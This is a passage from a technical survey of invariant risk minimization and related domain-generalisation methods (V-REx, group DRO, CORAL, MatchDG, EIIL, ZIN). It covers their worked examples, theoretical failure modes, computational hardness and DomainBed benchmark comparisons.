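In the three-variable example, the noise in $Y$ has variance 1 in both environments, while the variances of $X_1$ and of the noise $N_2$ in $X_2$ rise from 1 to 4. The best two-feature predictor in the first environment is $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$. If we multiply its output by $w$, its risk is

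$$(1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + \left(1-\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{w^2}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}(N_2).$$

The derivative at $w = 1$ is $\tfrac12\,(\mathrm{Var}(N_2) - 1)$. This is 0 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, so the penalty is 2.25 before it is multiplied by $\lambda$. The slope is positive because the outputs are too large for the second environment. Shrinking them by a seventh would reduce the risk there from 1.25 to 1.14. The predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has risk $(1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + 1$. The slope of this risk at $w = 1$ is 0 in both environments, so the predictor has no penalty.

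The only other linear predictor with zero penalty always outputs 0. Its total risk over the two environments is 7, compared with 2 for $X_1$, so a large $\lambda$ makes $X_1$ the best choice. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives $\tfrac57 X_1 + \tfrac27 X_2$, with a total risk of 1.43 and a penalty of 0.12, so $X_1$ scores better than this predictor only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.8. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that the objective is not convex, so training can settle on different solutions depending on where it starts.

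For linear systems, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a representation $\Phi$ that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all others, if the training environments are varied enough. The theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features that $\Phi$ keeps. With 784 inputs and ten features, that means at least 853 environments. They call this requirement pessimistic because two or three environments were enough in their experiments.

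### Colored MNIST

The best-known of these experiments uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues produced each image of Colored MNIST in three steps:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0, and 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Switch the label with probability 25%. The digit's shape then indicates the right label 75% of the time in every environment.
3. Colour the digit red for class 1 and green for class 0, then switch the colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

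Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A rule that uses only colour would therefore be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing. The best rule that ignores colour would be right 75% of the time in both.

Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only greyscale images, and so could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM thus achieved most of the test accuracy that was possible without colour. At the IRM network's most extreme outputs, the share of images in class 1 still differed between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few such images to estimate the difference well.

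This kind of classifier outputs its confidence in a class as log-odds, so scaling the output makes the classifier more or less confident. The slope of the risk therefore measures how the risk changes as the classifier's confidence changes. A network that relies on colour and is 85% confident is overconfident in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident in the other, so no single scale suits both. For a network that relies on shape, 75% confidence suits every environment.

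With cross-entropy loss, however, the resulting penalty for the colour rule is only about 0.015, while the shape rule's total risk is about 0.28 higher. The shape rule therefore has the lower penalised loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. Choosing $\lambda$ without seeing the test environment is hard, because the colour rule scores higher on every measure of accuracy on the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) reports the same accuracies for IRM and notes that some results on this task came from tuning on the test set.

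Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, ran similar experiments on text. They kept the language model DistilBERT fixed and trained a single linear layer on top of it, so that ordinary training and IRMv1 adjusted the same parameters. In one set-up, they inserted tokens into book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful. The tokens matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but always pointed to the wrong label in the test data. Ordinary training scored 11.7% on the test data and IRMv1 67.2%. IRMv1 did better in all nine of their set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data.

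These were favourable conditions, because the researchers built the shortcuts themselves and made their strength differ between environments. If a shortcut is equally strong in every environment, IRM can't detect it and gives the same result as ordinary training. Large networks trained in full may also behave differently from a single layer.

Another of their experiments shows that a large penalty can lower overall accuracy. They inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name reduced accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With $\lambda = 100$, it reduced accuracy only from 71.6% to 67.1%. But overall accuracy on the test reviews, which included unaltered reviews and ones with helpful names, was 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for ordinary training. With $\lambda = 10$, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly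 higher than with ordinary training.

### What should stay the same?

IRM requires the best classifier to be the same in every environment. Other methods equalise the risks or the distribution of the features across environments, or concentrate on the group with the highest risk. The choice of method matters even in the three-variable example. The table gives the linear predictor each method selects when its penalty is large. The test environment has the same variances as environment 1, but $X_2 = -Y + N_2$.

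| Method | What it equalises or minimises | Coefficients of $X_1$, $X_2$ | Error in environments 1 and 2 | Error in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Average risk | 5/7, 2/7 | 0.59, 0.84 | 2.06 |
| IRM | Best classifier | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| V-REx | Risks | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Group DRO | Highest risk | 4/5, 1/5 | 0.68, 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Distribution matching | Distribution of features | 0, 0 | 2, 5 | 2 |

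### Equal risks

Krueger and colleagues proposed V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation. It adds the variance of the environments' risks to the ordinary objective:

$$\min_f \ \sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

If a model relies on colour, its risk is lower in environments where colour is more reliable. A large $\beta$ removes this difference, even if that raises the risk in the easier environment. On Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 71.5% in training and 68.7% in testing, about the same as IRM. Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks identify the causal coefficients in linear systems if there are three distinct interventions on each feature, all causes of the target are measured, and the target is equally noisy for all inputs.

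The condition on noise matters in the three-variable example if the variance of $Y$'s own noise rises from 1 to 2 in the second environment. The $X_1$ predictor then has risks of 1 and 2, because $Y$ has become harder to predict. No linear predictor has equal risks, and the one with the smallest gap, $\tfrac34 X_1 + \tfrac14 X_2$, uses the effect, $X_2$. IRM still gives $X_1$ a penalty of zero. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, V-REx also did poorly and IRM did well when noise in the target differed between environments.

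The reverse happens when the distribution of inputs differs between training environments. Krueger and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST in which some digits or shades were much more common in one training environment than in the other, and V-REx did better than IRM on all of them. They then tried 340 random combinations of settings for each version. When the imbalance was severe, IRM never beat guessing and V-REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, so V-REx was still very sensitive to its settings.

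V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments, so it can penalise an invariant predictor. Some pictures are harder to classify than others, whichever features a model uses, and an invariant predictor has a higher risk in an environment with more of them. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) proposes comparing weighted risks instead, with weights that correct for differences between environments in how often the invariant features occur. Inputs that occur in only one environment get a weight of zero, so the method needs some overlap between environments.

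Exactly equal risks are not always desirable either. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with ten causes of a target and one effect that copies the target in almost the same way in every environment. A classifier that uses all the causes is wrong 20% of the time in both training environments and in the test environment. One that uses only the effect is wrong 3% and 5% of the time in the training environments and 4% in the test environment. With a large enough $\beta$, V-REx would select the classifier with the constant 20% error.

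### The worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest risk among a set of known groups $g$:

$$\min_f \ \max_g R^g(f).$$

If the groups are the training environments, group DRO protects against any new mixture of them, but not against more extreme changes. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. Group DRO therefore amounts to ordinary training with the environments weighted differently. In the three-variable example, all the weight falls on the second environment, and the resulting predictor still uses $X_2$. On Colored MNIST, group DRO with environments as groups reached only 22.3% test accuracy.

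Krueger and colleagues extend it by allowing negative weights for the environments with lower risks. This is the same function that Wang, Hu and colleagues minimised to find causal coefficients. As the negative weights grow, the solution approaches equal risks.

Group DRO works better when the groups isolate the spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A rule that relies on the background fails on two of the groups, so its worst-group risk can no longer be low.

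Changing the objective alone was not enough. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss in every group close to zero and leaves group DRO almost nothing to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights to prevent the network from fitting every image. With this penalty, test accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. Average accuracies were 96.6% and 95.7% respectively. Stopping training early instead of adding the penalty gave similar results.

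Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so researchers must already know which feature is spurious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes group DRO as a method for observed shifts between groups, with no general guarantee for new data. IRM needs only a label for the environment each example came from.

### Matching the distribution of features

A different family of methods makes the features look alike in every environment, so that $\Phi(X) \perp E$. Adversarial methods train a second classifier $g$ to guess the environment from the features, while the network learns features that make $g$ fail:

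$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_g\ \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{env}}(g \circ \Phi),$$

where $L_{\text{env}}$ is the loss of $g$. In practice, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the training signal that passes from $g$ to $\Phi$, as *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes. Moment-matching methods compare summary statistics directly. The method CORAL, for example, penalises

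$$\lambda \sum_{e \neq e'} \big\| \mathrm{Cov}(\Phi(X^e)) - \mathrm{Cov}(\Phi(X^{e'})) \big\|^2 .$$

These methods remove features whose distribution changes, whether or not their relationship to the target does. In the three-variable example, the cause $X_1$ changes only in variance, and its relationship to the target stays the same. No linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ other than the constant 0 has the same variance in both environments, so matching discards both variables.

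Changes in the frequency of the label cause a similar problem. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments in which 50% and 90% of cases are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, the model must predict "positive" equally often in both. A model that does so half the time is wrong on at least 40% of cases in the second environment. (Arjovsky and colleagues put its accuracy there at no more than 20%, but up to 60% is possible.)

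Matching the features separately within each class, so that $\Phi(X) \perp E \mid Y$, avoids this. It should also work on Colored MNIST, because shape has the same distribution within each class in every environment. But Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, show that it can still select the wrong feature. In their counterexample, the label is 1 if a hidden quantity $x_c$ is at least 0, and otherwise it is 0. The model sees $x_1 = x_c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, where the shift $\alpha$ depends on the environment. Values are spread evenly over these ranges:

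| Environment | $\alpha$ | $x_c$, label 1 | $x_c$, label 0 | $x_1$, label 1 | $x_1$, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In training, the shift in $\alpha$ exactly offsets the shift in $x_c$, so $x_1$ has the same distribution within each class in both environments and passes the matching test. The rule "label 1 if $x_1$ is at least 1.5" makes no training errors, but in the test environment it correctly labels only a quarter of the cases with label 1, and its accuracy is 62.5%. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ equals $x_c$ and classifies every case correctly, but it fails the matching test because the distribution of $x_c$ within each class changes.

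IRM and V-REx would not have ruled out $x_1$ either. $x_1$ predicts the label perfectly in both training environments, so the best classifier and the risk are the same in each. Mahajan and colleagues observed a related effect in real networks, where the IRM penalty fell towards zero along with the training error under ordinary training.

Their remedy is to penalise the distance between the representations of inputs that show the same object in different environments, such as one digit at two angles. They tested this on artificial data with a simple feature whose reliability varied between environments and a more complex one that was stable. In the test environment, ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy, six methods that match distributions (three of them within classes) reached 53.0% to 64.7%, and matching by object reached 77.8%.

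Few datasets record which inputs show the same object, so MatchDG learns to pair similar inputs of the same class. When trained on digits rotated by 30 and 45 degrees and tested on upright digits and digits rotated by 90 degrees, it scored 69.7%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary training, 59.5% for IRM and 80.4% for training with the true pairs.

### Later versions of IRM

One group of later methods adds a limit on how much information the representation keeps. If an invariant feature determines the label completely, a representation that contains both this feature and a spurious one still satisfies IRM's constraint, because the spurious feature adds nothing to the best prediction. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes how Ahuja and colleagues dealt with this case in 2021 by adding an information bottleneck. *Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*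 (2024) applies the same idea to graphs, such as networks of linked items. Written as a single objective, it is

$$\max_\Phi \ I(\Phi(X); Y) - \beta\, I(\Phi(X); X),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The term with $\beta$ favours representations that discard whatever the prediction does not need. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a study from 2024 found that IRM with a bottleneck gave consistently calibrated predictions across environments, meaning that its stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies about equally well in each.

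*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) shows that IRM's penalty, a squared gradient, is a form of total variation, which measures how much a function changes over its whole range. Here the function is the risk, which changes as the classifier changes. The paper proposes using the absolute size of the gradient instead, a version that in image processing removes noise while preserving sharp edges. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn the penalty's weight $\lambda$ during training instead of fixing it. Training alternates between reducing the whole objective and strengthening the penalty until the two are in balance. This did better than the fixed version in most of their experiments, but it doesn't help if the training environments don't reveal the spurious feature.

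Some recent work creates its own environments. Reasoning problems, for example, don't come sorted into environments, so Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, build sets of problems that share the same logical structure and use these sets as environments to train language models.

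## Why does invariant training fail even when an invariant predictor exists?

IRM allows any representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. An invariant predictor satisfies this constraint, but predictors that use spurious features can too. Among these, IRM selects the one with the lowest training risk, which often uses spurious features because they help predict the training labels.

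### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated how many environments are needed to exclude such predictors. In their model, the label is 1 or −1, and each example has some invariant features and $d_s$ spurious ones. All features vary randomly around averages that have opposite signs for the two labels. The invariant features have the same averages in every environment, while the averages of the spurious features vary between environments. They assume unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

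If the input and the representation are both linear functions of these features, every useful solution of IRM ignores the spurious features when there are more than $d_s$ environments, apart from rare coincidences. With $d_s$ or fewer environments, the best solution uses them.

In an invented example, photographs have two spurious features, greenness and brightness, each with a variance of 1. For cows, they average 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For camels, the averages have the opposite sign. The sum of the two features then averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both and satisfies IRM's constraint. It is wrong on about 0.2% of photographs, compared with 16% for a classifier based on an invariant feature with averages of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1. But in a new environment where greenness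 and brightness both average −1 for cows and 1 for camels, the sum-based classifier is wrong on 92% of photographs.

A third training environment in which both features average 1 for cows would exclude the sum, which averages only 2 there. No other weighting of the two features would work either. If $\mu_e$ contains the averages in environment $e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance, the weights $p$ have to satisfy

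$$p^\top \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every } e,$$

with the same constant $c$ throughout. Each environment adds one equation. Two weights can satisfy two equations, but a third equation usually leaves only weights of zero.

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a lower threshold than Arjovsky and colleagues. For 784 inputs and ten invariant features, Arjovsky's theorem requires 853 environments, while Rosenfeld's requires 775 if all the other dimensions are spurious. Rosenfeld's threshold can be much lower than that because it depends on the number of spurious features rather than the number of inputs. But Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that fewer environments than their threshold are not enough.

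If the input is a non-linear function of the features, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside a ball around each training environment's average, and all features everywhere else, as ordinary training would. With 100 spurious features, and balls whose radius is 1.4 times an example's typical distance from the average, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside. The IRM penalty is therefore almost zero, and it would take an enormous dataset to distinguish this predictor from the invariant one. In an environment far from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one. If the spurious features are strongly reversed there, its error rate is about 97.5% or more.

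This construction proves that a bad solution exists, but it doesn't show that training finds it. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) object in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that the predictor changes abruptly at the edge of each ball, which real networks may not do. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where each one lies.

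They also show that two environments can be enough under other assumptions. Suppose that inputs and labels have finitely many possible values, and that every probability is an analytic function (one that a power series can describe) of some parameter that differs between environments. Two randomly chosen environments then almost always exclude every representation that isn't invariant. There are only finitely many of these, and for each one, the average label for some output of the representation changes with the parameter. An analytic function that isn't constant almost never has the same value at two random points. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, the possible weightings form a continuum, and each environment removes only one dimension of it.

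With few environments, developers cannot check whether they have enough. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, study models that are optimal in every training environment, and assume that the training data cover all values of the causal features. They list three further conditions, each of which would guarantee success elsewhere:

- The representation is invariant.
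- The training environments cover every combination of causal and spurious features.
- The model stays optimal under every transformation that leaves the causal features unchanged.

None of these can be verified from a few environments. The third suggests training on altered copies of the data, but developers would need to know which alterations are harmless. Vuong and colleagues argue that a representation must keep all the information in the invariant features, and that methods which align features across environments can destroy some of it. They argue that combining several models makes such losses less likely. Their own method still aligns features, but in a way that should preserve this information.

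### The gap between IRM and its penalty

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, penalises the slope of the risk as all outputs are multiplied by the same factor. Kamath and colleagues show that this slope can be zero for a predictor that isn't invariant. They reduce Colored MNIST to two features, shape $X_1$ and colour $X_2$. Both features and the label take values of 1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the predictors that minimise each objective with unlimited data and a loss of half the squared error.

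| Objective | Weight of shape | Weight of colour | Loss in training | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact constraint | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ordinary training does, and its reliance grows with $\lambda$. When shape and colour agree, its output has magnitude 0.96, while the best predictions in the two training environments have magnitudes 0.95 and 0.93. When they disagree, its output has magnitude 0.29, while the best predictions have magnitudes 0.38 and 0.50. The output is slightly too large when shape and colour agree and too small when they disagree. These errors have opposite effects on the slope and cancel exactly.

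Adding more environments of this kind doesn't help. For a given predictor, the slope is a linear function of how often colour disagrees with the label, so if the slope is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them. Solving the equations shows that predictors with this flaw exist only if shape disagrees with the label less than about 15% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so the problem doesn't arise.

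The effect was weaker in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with the rates from the table, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training in the test environment, but not worse. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processes shape and colour separately, which is closer to the theory.

V-REx would choose the predictor that uses only shape in this example, because the label is equally noisy in every environment. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose reversing IRM's condition by requiring the average output for each label to match across environments. This would also exclude colour here, but it assumes that invariant features have the same average within each class in every environment, which was false in the counterexample by Mahajan and colleagues.

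The exact constraint can also fail. In a finite sample, every relationship differs slightly between environments, so often no useful predictor satisfies the constraint. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point, and the only predictor that still satisfied it output 0 for every input. A finite $\lambda$ allows small differences but is hard to choose. There may also be several invariant predictors. In another of their examples, one has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, but IRM selects another whose loss is lower in the training environments and up to 0.50 elsewhere.

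### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can make the penalty vanish by fitting the training data closely. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training risk is at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|^2 \le 2L\delta,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the slope can change as $w$ changes. The proof uses the fact that the risk can't be negative. If the slope were steep while the risk was close to zero, a small change in $w$ would push the risk below zero. A low training risk therefore forces a low penalty, whichever features the network uses.

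Lin and colleagues point out that every model with zero training risk is an exact solution of both IRM and IRMv1, because no classifier can do better in any training environment. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that fitting the training data perfectly can rule out invariance.

Lin and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST in the ordinary way and measured the IRM penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the network learned to use colour, then fell to zero as it memorised the images. At that point, 60% to 70% of its test predictions were still sensitive to colour. The penalty reached zero sooner in larger networks and with less data.

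Their remedy replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers, based on how plausible each one is given the data. They estimate one distribution from each environment's data alone and another from the pooled data. The penalty for each environment is the difference in how well its own distribution and the pooled one explain its labels. A distribution is harder to overfit than a single classifier, and this method did better than earlier versions of IRM on four datasets. But it treats only the classifier as uncertain, so the feature extractor could still memorise the data. It also approximates the distributions with independent normal distributions.

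Yoshida and Slavakis change the penalty instead. They square each example's slope before averaging, so positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. They also give extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty and negative weight to the others, which imitates an environment more extreme than any in the training data. With two environments, the penalty could be twice the larger value minus the smaller one. They report better accuracy than earlier versions of IRM on simulated data and four image datasets. They assume that new environments differ from the training environments in the same ways as those differ from each other. The underlying problem also remains, because every example's slope is zero once the network fits all the labels perfectly. And if the labels are noisy, even the invariant predictor has a penalty above zero.

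Smaller networks overfit less but are harder to train. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) addresses this dilemma by making a large network sparse, so that it uses only some of its connections. This method assumes that the invariant features need few connections and that training keeps the right ones.

### The cost of finding the invariant features

Even with enough environments, unlimited data and an exact test of invariance, finding the invariant features can still be computationally hard. Invariant causal prediction tests every set of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose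 solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that is impossible.

The hardness result holds even for linear prediction with two environments whose variances and covariances are known exactly. The problem is to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero best linear predictor in both environments. The proof translates 3SAT, a known NP-hard problem, into this one. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or not-B or C" can all be true at once.

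1. Each condition has three parts and therefore seven ways to be true. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each way, plus one extra feature.
2. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated, and the best coefficient of every feature is 1, whichever set it belongs to.
3. In the second environment, two features are correlated if they contradict each other, for example because one needs A to be true and the other needs it to be false. Features that belong to the same condition are also correlated.
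4. The remaining numbers are such that all coefficients equal 1 again only if the set contains the extra feature and exactly one way of satisfying each condition, with no contradictions.

An invariant set is therefore a solution to the puzzle. The problem stays hard even if at most one invariant set exists, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose among many. Finding a predictor close to an invariant one is also hard. In ordinary sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods that can't find the exact set of relevant features still predict reasonably well.

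The proof concerns the worst case, and additional assumptions can make the problem easy, as those of Wang and colleagues about random disturbances do. Gu and colleagues propose a different method, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} R^e(b) + \gamma \sum_j v_j\,|b_j|,$$

where $R^e(b)$ is the mean squared error and $v_j$ measures how much the best prediction from feature $j$ alone varies between environments. In the earlier example with one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$, the coefficient of $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments, so $v_1 = 0$. The coefficient of $X_2$ alone is 2/3 in one and 5/9 in the other. After scaling the features to unit variance, any $\gamma$ above about 3.5 removes $X_2$ and leaves the causal equation. Smaller values give a compromise between the causal predictor and ordinary regression.

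This simple version assumes that the causes are uncorrelated in every environment. If two causes are correlated and the correlation changes, the coefficient of each cause taken alone also changes, and the method penalises both. A more general version computes $v_j$ from larger sets of features. It needs weaker assumptions but more computation, and the amount of computation is again exponential if the method uses sets of every size.

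### Diversity and sample size

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask whether the problem is also hard for random samples of data. They hide one predictive combination of a few features among many others and add a spurious feature whose relationship to the label differs between two environments. An exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a moderate number of samples. A fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse-pattern detection problem, which they assume is hard. The result depends on this assumption, and they use related problems to motivate it but don't derive it from them.

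They also calculate how many samples are necessary without any limit on computation. In a linear model where environments change only how the label influences the spurious features, the number per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,D^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $k$ the number of invariant ones, and $D$ measures how much the spurious features differ between environments. Halving the diversity $D$ therefore quadruples the number of samples. If $D$ is zero, no amount of data is enough. The formula also assumes that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, which takes at least $d-k+1$ environments. This matches the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, since $d-k$ is the number of spurious dimensions. The Bayesian method of Wu and colleagues has a similar property, because its probabilities provably concentrate on the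 true set faster when the environments are more varied.

Zhou and colleagues list four conditions under which fast methods can do nearly as well as an exhaustive search:

- The invariant part involves only a few features.
- A matrix that compares the environments clearly separates invariant from spurious directions.
- Spurious features change their correlations or other simple statistics between environments, and invariant ones do not.
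- Invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, so a method can test them one at a time.

In the simulations, the exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. Diversity had the largest effect. A fast method identified 20% of the invariant features when diversity was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%.

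The image experiments are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's accuracy on the worst group rose from 74% to 86% in the setting the paper calls more diverse, but ordinary training also improved, from 68% to 84%. The shortcut was weaker in the more diverse setting, which could explain both gains. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ordinary training on the worst group by seven percentage points even when colour was equally reliable in all training environments, which the theory doesn't explain. The paper suggests checking how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If the correlation hardly varies, the paper recommends collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones.

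### Data without environment labels

All of these methods need to know which environment each example came from, and many datasets don't record this. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), a method that Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel introduced in 2021, tries to reconstruct the environments in three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep this model fixed and divide the examples into the two groups that give it the largest IRM penalty.
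3. Train a new model with an invariance method and use these groups as environments.

In the cows and camels example, shape gives the right answer for 80% of all photographs and grass for 85%. Suppose their errors are independent and the reference model uses only grass, the more accurate feature. The penalty is largest if one group contains the photographs the model gets right and the other contains those it gets wrong. Grass is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 80% of the time in both. Invariant training on these groups therefore discards grass and keeps shape.

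But if shape were right 90% of the time, the reference model would use shape. Shape's reliability would then differ between the groups, while grass would be right 85% of the time in both, so invariant training would discard shape and keep grass. EIIL therefore depends on ordinary training learning the spurious feature first.

*A Step Towards the Applicability of Algorithms Based on Invariant Causal Learning* (Guerrero Santillan, 2023) instead uses a decision tree to split the data by the value of each feature, then applies invariant causal prediction. This worked well in a few small simulations. But if the feature is an effect of the target, splitting on it violates the condition that Peters and colleagues set for such splits. Guerrero Santillan acknowledges that the method can't determine the direction of causation.

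No method can identify the invariant feature from pooled data in general, because the same pooled data can come from different sets of environments. Suppose shape is right 80% of the time in two equally large environments, and grass is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the pooled data, both features are right for 68% of photographs, only grass for 17%, only shape for 12% and neither for 3%. Now suppose instead that grass is right 85% of the time in both environments, and shape 70% in one and 90% in the other. The pooled percentages are the same, but the invariant feature is now grass instead of shape. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The 2022 paper that introduced ZIN, a method for learning invariance without environment labels, proves a general result of this kind.

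Additional information can resolve the ambiguity. This could be an assumption about what ordinary training learns first, as in EIIL, or knowledge of which changes do not affect the label, which can come from pairs of photographs that show the same animal in different places.

ZIN learns how to divide the data using a recorded variable, such as the date or location. This works under two conditions. First, the variable must contain no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, some division based on the variable must produce groups in which that feature relates differently to the label. The date of a photograph would meet the second condition if grass became a less reliable sign of cows over the years. It would fail the first if cows became more common, because an animal with a given shape would then be more likely to be a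 cow in later photographs.

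## Do invariant predictors beat ordinary training on real shifts?

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, the task of learning from several environments and predicting well in a new one. Many of their papers reported gains over ordinary training, but they used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so readers couldn't tell whether the gains came from the methods or from these differences.

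### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software package that trains every method with the same networks, data and tuning budget to make the comparison fair. The first version covered nine methods and seven image datasets. Three of the datasets are Colored MNIST, a set of rotated digits, and the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. The other four show everyday objects, and their environments are either different photo collections or different styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.

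Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time and trained on the others. For each method and hidden environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

Developers also need a way to choose among the 20 combinations, which include, for example, different weights $\lambda$ for the IRM penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until its inventors say how to make this choice, because every way of choosing relies on an assumption about the new environment. They compared three:

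1. Set aside some examples from each training environment and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new environment resembles the old ones.
2. Leave out each training environment in turn and choose the settings that do best, on average, on the one left out. This assumes that old and new environments come from the same population of environments.
3. Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the hidden environment. Developers wouldn't normally have such examples, so this "oracle" only indicates how much better the choice could be.

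The table gives each method's accuracy in the hidden environments, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | Approach | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises average error | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | Same best classifier everywhere | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to environments with larger errors | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
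| CORAL | Matches means and covariances of features | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | Matches whole distributions of features | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | Matches features adversarially | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
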